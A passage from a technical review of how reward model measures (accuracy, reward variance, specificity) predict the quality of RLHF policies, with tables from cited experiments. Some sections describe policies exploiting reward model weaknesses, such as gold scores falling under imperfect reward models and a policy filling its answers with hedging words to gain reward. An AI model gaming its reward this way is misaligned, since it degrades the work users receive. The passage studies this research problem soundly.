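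So the committee was partly filtering prompts, although it voted only on labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar connection in *When Data is the Algorithm*. A language model graded the prompts in five preference datasets and rated 35% of those in HelpSteer as average or worse. In most of the datasets, a reward model also gave chosen answers higher scores when the prompts were better.

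The two methods that select prompts by their tags discard about 96% of HH-RLHF without checking any labels, yet they raise the average reward from 6.00 to about 6.7. Selecting complex prompts beat no cleaning in 25 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. A policy trained for one pass over a smaller dataset takes fewer steps and may drift less from its starting point, which could help regardless of which pairs remain.

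The benchmark cannot separate these explanations because it has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random. It also applies the cleaning to the fine-tuning stage before DPO, where the policy learns to imitate the chosen answers. Removing a pair with a nonsensical prompt may help at that stage even if the pair's label is correct. A reward model does not imitate the chosen answers, so the same filter might help it much less.

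A later paper, *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), removes DPO pairs at random as a control. It compares this with removing the pairs with the lowest reward gaps, over several training runs, and measures how well the policies rank held-out pairs.

Yao and colleagues compared a stricter kind of selection with a random subset of equal size. Their policy, Mistral-7B, wrote 54,236 answers. Three copies of a language model scored each answer, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. They kept only the 1,871 answers that all three rated high or all three rated low. The table compares policies trained on different selections. It gives their scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, and IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions.

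| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| High or low scores, agreement not required | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3% |
| High or low scores with agreement | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

The gap between random and selected data is well outside the variation across four runs, so having less data does not by itself explain the benefit. The IFEval gain is especially useful evidence because no language model judges it. But this selection also creates the labels, so the experiment does not show the effect of removing errors from existing human labels.

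The third row is harder to trust. Its selection drops a rule that the variance of the three scores must be below 2.5. All three scores must already lie between 7 and 10, or between 1 and 4, which limits their variance to 2, or to 3 by the sample formula. The rule should therefore remove few answers or none, but Yao and colleagues report that it removed more than half. Until they explain this, the comparison is poor evidence that agreement between judges is what matters.

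Djuhera and colleagues also scored their policies without a reward model, using 14 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. They pooled five datasets and kept a pair if its prompt was good and a reward model scored the chosen answer reasonably high and above the rejected one. The filtered set was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. A Llama policy trained on the filtered set averaged 54.2%, compared with 54.0% for TuluDPO, but did worse on coding and instruction following. The filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning. When the team put back 20,000 pairs, some with only average prompts, the average score rose to 56.0%.

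## Which measures of a reward model predict the policy trained on it

Training a policy is the real test of a reward model, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every version of a filtered dataset. Teams therefore choose reward models by accuracy or another measure that is easy to compute, and since 2024 several research groups have checked how well such measures predict the policy's performance. Accuracy predicts it well for best-of-N sampling but less well for reinforcement learning, which also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the answers that the policy generates.

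### Accuracy and policy quality in two experiments from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model to improve the same policy, once with best-of-N sampling and once with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

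For every pair, Wen and colleagues compared the copy's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved. A share of 60% means that using the copy raised the gold score 60% as much as using the gold model itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. They call the relationship weak, although by most standards these correlations are moderate to strong. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 90 independent pairs. Copies with similar accuracy also led to quite different policies.

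They checked whether simple random error could explain the results. Suppose a copy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let $d$ be the expected rise in the gold score for each point that the copy's score rises. The paper solves for the relationship between $d$ and accuracy $a$ numerically, but it has a short exact form:

$$d = \cos^2(180^\circ \times a).$$

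An accuracy of 90% gives $d = 0.90$, 75% gives 0.50 and 65% gives 0.21. In the experiments, however, accuracy alone did not determine how much of the apparent improvement was real. With the noise-free model as gold, best-of-N sampling barely reduced the gold score however many answers it chose from. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, the gold score eventually fell for nearly every copy, including copies of similar accuracy. Some of the copies' errors must therefore have been concentrated in answers that they scored highly.

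The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely on pairs of middling and poor answers, and PPO results most closely on pairs of the best and middling answers. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so mistakes in ranking the best answers probably harm its results more.

ECE barely predicted the policies' results. In a test with five answers per prompt, its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy. This is weak evidence against calibration, because calibration could have had little effect in this experiment. Best-of-N ignores the size of reward gaps, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a drift penalty for the rewards to outweigh.

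Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that their best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They trained three T5 language models to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models had trained for different numbers of steps, so their accuracy varied, ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance.

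The result is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. Chen and colleagues looked for the best policy among many, and only one reward model per task could be the most accurate. Even if accuracy helped somewhat, the best policy would often come from a different reward model by chance. The reward models that judged the policies were also hardly better than the ones under test, and the one that judged relevance had an accuracy of 69.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting and that those that produce better policies give more varied rewards. But for factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one.

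### Tests with human votes and with more reward models

Both experiments relied on reward models to judge the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people instead. They built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 votes between chatbots, cast by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. It also has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

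LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* compares reward models' benchmark results with human votes on policies trained on their preferences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine public reward models each selected chosen and rejected answers from these, and the team used DPO to train a separate policy on each model's selections. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes between the policies. The table lists each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's hard prompts and its policy's Arena score, calculated with a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes.

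| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork (Llama), 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma), 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |

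The two columns have a correlation of 0.71. LMArena reports that accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations the team examined.

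Here too, reward models with similar accuracy did not always produce similar policies. The two InternLM2 models differ by one percentage point in accuracy, but the policies trained on them differ by 31 points in Arena score, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. A model can also agree with human votes for the wrong reason. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers the longer answer, reached 59.8% accuracy on the hard prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models.

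Other measures were much worse predictors. A reward model can rank the benchmark's 20 chatbots by how often it prefers their answers, but how closely that ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Judging by the published figures, the benchmark's Brier score also had a correlation near zero on the hard prompts. But this score concerns the ranking of whole chatbots, not the probability that one answer beats another, so it does not test whether reward gaps are well calibrated.

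The experiment could not have detected an effect of the size of the reward gaps, because the DPO training data recorded only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. A reward model that scored the chosen answer 0.01 higher than the rejected one would have produced the same data as a model that scored it 10 higher.

Frick and colleagues also report that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results for top reward models. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N sampling results. They had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then calculated how well the model would have done with each of 113 reward models picking its answers.

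The new benchmark is harder, but the choice of reward models may explain part of the contrast. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and predicting that a good reward model will beat a poor one is easier than ranking nine strong ones. Best-of-N is also the use closest to the benchmark's task of picking one answer out of four.

Malik and colleagues trained PPO policies with 17 reward models, again starting from the Tulu model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Benchmark scores could be used to roughly identify the poorest reward models, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality, about as good as the DPO version. The team kept the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline and may have made the reward models look more alike than they were.

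The exceptions occurred when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, such as a Llama reward model with a Tulu policy, or had trained on a different kind of prompt. Policies were much worse in these cases. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all. A fixed benchmark score cannot predict these failures, because it is the same whichever policy the team plans to train.

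### Low reward variance and slow training

In 2025 a mathematical result offered one reason why the policy matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary over the answers that a particular policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two such answers:

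$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy. A perfectly accurate reward model can still have almost no reward variance.

They prove that low variance slows training. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where the variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Training is slow because a policy gradient algorithm makes answers more likely when they score above the policy's average and less likely when they score below it. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the algorithm barely changes their probabilities.

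The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but real algorithms estimate gradients from samples. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training.

An invented example shows how a less accurate reward model can lead to a better policy. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B about half the time each, and answer C almost never. A is better than B, which is better than C. Both reward models below give scores between −1 and 1.

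| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0025 |
| Model Q | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

Model P uses nearly its whole range to separate C from the rest, which helps little because the policy almost never writes C. Model Q puts B and C in the wrong order but separates A and B widely. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer and training has no drift penalty, raising the share of A from 50% to 90% takes 20 times as long with model P as with model Q, because the time is inversely proportional to the reward gap between A and B.

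Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version for policies of this simple kind. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The proof does not show how common such reward models are.

To test the theory, the team trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, and labelled all the pairs with ArmoRM. They also trained the policy with ArmoRM itself and with a compressed version that kept ArmoRM's ranking but narrowed its gaps. All seven sets of rewards had the same overall scale.

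| Source of rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy correlated at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, some imperfect reward models raised the gold score faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gold score leveled off earlier under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

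The correlations cover the five trained models and compressed ArmoRM, but not ArmoRM itself. The team designed the compressed version to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and this one model strongly influences the negative correlations for accuracy. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers produce the same ordering, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The comparison between ArmoRM and its compressed version is more convincing because their rankings are identical and only the reward gaps differ, and training with the compressed version was clearly slower.

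In a second experiment, the team used four public reward models with several policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold score did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Variance measures how fast a policy changes but not whether the change is useful, which depends partly on accuracy.

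### Larger gaps are not better in themselves

Wider reward gaps are not valuable in themselves, because multiplying every reward by a constant $c > 1$ widens the gaps and multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$ without improving the reward model.

Best-of-N sampling does not change, because the top answer stays on top. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which agrees with the earlier argument about order consistency. For reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, where $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the new objective is

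$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,D\right).$$

Multiplying every reward by $c$ leads to the same best policy as keeping the original rewards and changing the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/c$. Doubling every gap is therefore equivalent to halving the penalty. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ halves every gap, which is equivalent to doubling the penalty. Before training reaches the best policy, larger rewards can also act like a higher learning rate. A team can change the penalty or the learning rate directly, without filtering any data.

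Some algorithms remove the constant. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common choice, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

This cancellation works only if every gap changes by the same factor, but random label flips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 2.20 and 4.60, and the training data compare the second and third answers only with the first. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the learned scores are 0, 1.05 and 1.35.

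| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, after group normalisation | −1.21 | −0.04 | 1.24 |
| 20% of labels flipped, after group normalisation | −1.38 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Training barely changes the probability of the middle answer with clean labels, but with the noisy labels it raises that probability nearly half as strongly as it raises the best answer's. Both rows rank the answers in the same order, but rescaling one row cannot produce the other.

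Rescaling also cannot fix model P from the earlier example without side effects. Multiplying its rewards by 20 would widen the gap between A and B to 2, as in model Q, but would also widen the gap between A and C to 40, so a single appearance of C would have a very large effect on training. Razin and colleagues add that when reward variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradients, and scaling up the rewards also amplifies that noise. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change the trends.

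The trained policy can therefore depend on the order of the answers, the relative sizes of the reward gaps, and the spread of scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. The mean reward gap on a fixed test set measures none of these, because it also depends on the overall scale of the rewards and the test pairs usually come from other language models. Widening all the gaps by the same factor has the same effect on the policy as lowering $\beta$. But a filter that restores wide gaps that label noise had compressed could improve the policy even if accuracy stays the same.

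### Scores that differ between equally good answers

Spread in a reward model's scores can also do harm. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to RewardBench 2's question about a colour of the rainbow, so any sizeable gap between their scores reflects something other than quality.

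They propose replacing accuracy with two measures. Both use a tolerance $\epsilon$, and a gap no larger than the tolerance counts as a tie.

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than $\epsilon$.
- **Specificity** is the probability that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other.

A reward model can have very high discriminative ability but low specificity. Suppose neighbouring quality levels are one point apart and the reward model adds a random error between −0.5 and 0.5 to every score. The model never ranks a worse answer above a better one. With a tolerance of 0.1, its discriminative ability is 99.5% for neighbouring levels, but its specificity is 19%. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this problem because they rarely include pairs of equally good answers.

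Viswanathan and colleagues measured real reward models on the Ties questions from RewardBench 2, with the tolerance set at 10% of the spread of scores on each question. Four leading reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% and a specificity of 35% to 45%. The low specificity probably overstates the problem, because the calculation treats all the wrong answers to a question as equally bad. A reward model therefore loses specificity when it scores a nearly correct answer above a nonsensical one, even though that ranking is reasonable.

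Their remedy, reward clustering, gives the same whole-number reward to answers with similar scores. It scores each answer four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, then uses the variation to estimate uncertainty and decide which differences are too small to count. Clustering raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability. For one model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79% and discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

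A controlled experiment shows how oversensitivity can damage a policy. Researchers trained reward models mostly on pairs in which one answer followed an instruction correctly and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, the two answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label always favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". With the 20% mixture, policies first got better at following instructions, then worse as they filled their answers with hedges. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved most of the improvement.

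Group normalisation may explain this pattern. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers, and the remaining spread comes from style. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these smaller differences up, so training favours hedging as strongly as it earlier favoured correctness. High reward variance is therefore useful only to the extent that it reflects differences in quality. Because the hedging labels were consistent, the experiment also tests the effect of label bias.

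The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with GRPO, using the four public reward models with and without clustering. They ran each combination three times at two strengths of drift penalty. The table gives the average results on IFEval, where the starting model scored 77.5%.

| Reward model | Original rewards, $\beta = 0.01$ | Clustered, $\beta = 0.01$ | Original rewards, $\beta = 0.05$ | Clustered, $\beta = 0.05$ |
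|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 52.6% | 55.8% | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Skywork, second version | 77.9% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GRM | 43.5% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| ArmoRM | 53.0% | 77.8% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

Clustering gave a higher average than the original rewards in all eight comparisons on IFEval, and in 18 of 24 when two mathematics tests are included. But many of these gains only made a decline smaller, since training with the original rewards often left the policy far worse than it started. For the first Skywork model and GRM, raising the drift penalty helped more than clustering did. Clustering may also work partly by limiting drift, because a group whose answers all get the same reward has no effect on the reward part of the update. The clearest evidence that clustering has a separate benefit comes from ArmoRM, where raising the penalty improved the policy's score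 by 7 points and clustering improved it by 20 to 25.

The results vary too much between runs to support the paper's claim that clustering never does significant harm. With the second Skywork model and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH test fell from 51.6% to 33.4%. The paper does not count this as a decline because the standard deviation was 28 points, but a spread that large over three runs means that at least one run failed badly. The paper's aggregate scores also differ from the averages of the individual results, so it is safer to rely on the individual results.

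It is still unclear whether specificity predicts the policy better than accuracy does. At the stronger penalty, the four reward models rank in the same order by specificity as by IFEval score with the original rewards. On the GSM8K mathematics test, their order matches discriminative ability instead. The two measures disagree only about which Skywork model ranks first, so four reward models are too few to show which measure predicts better.
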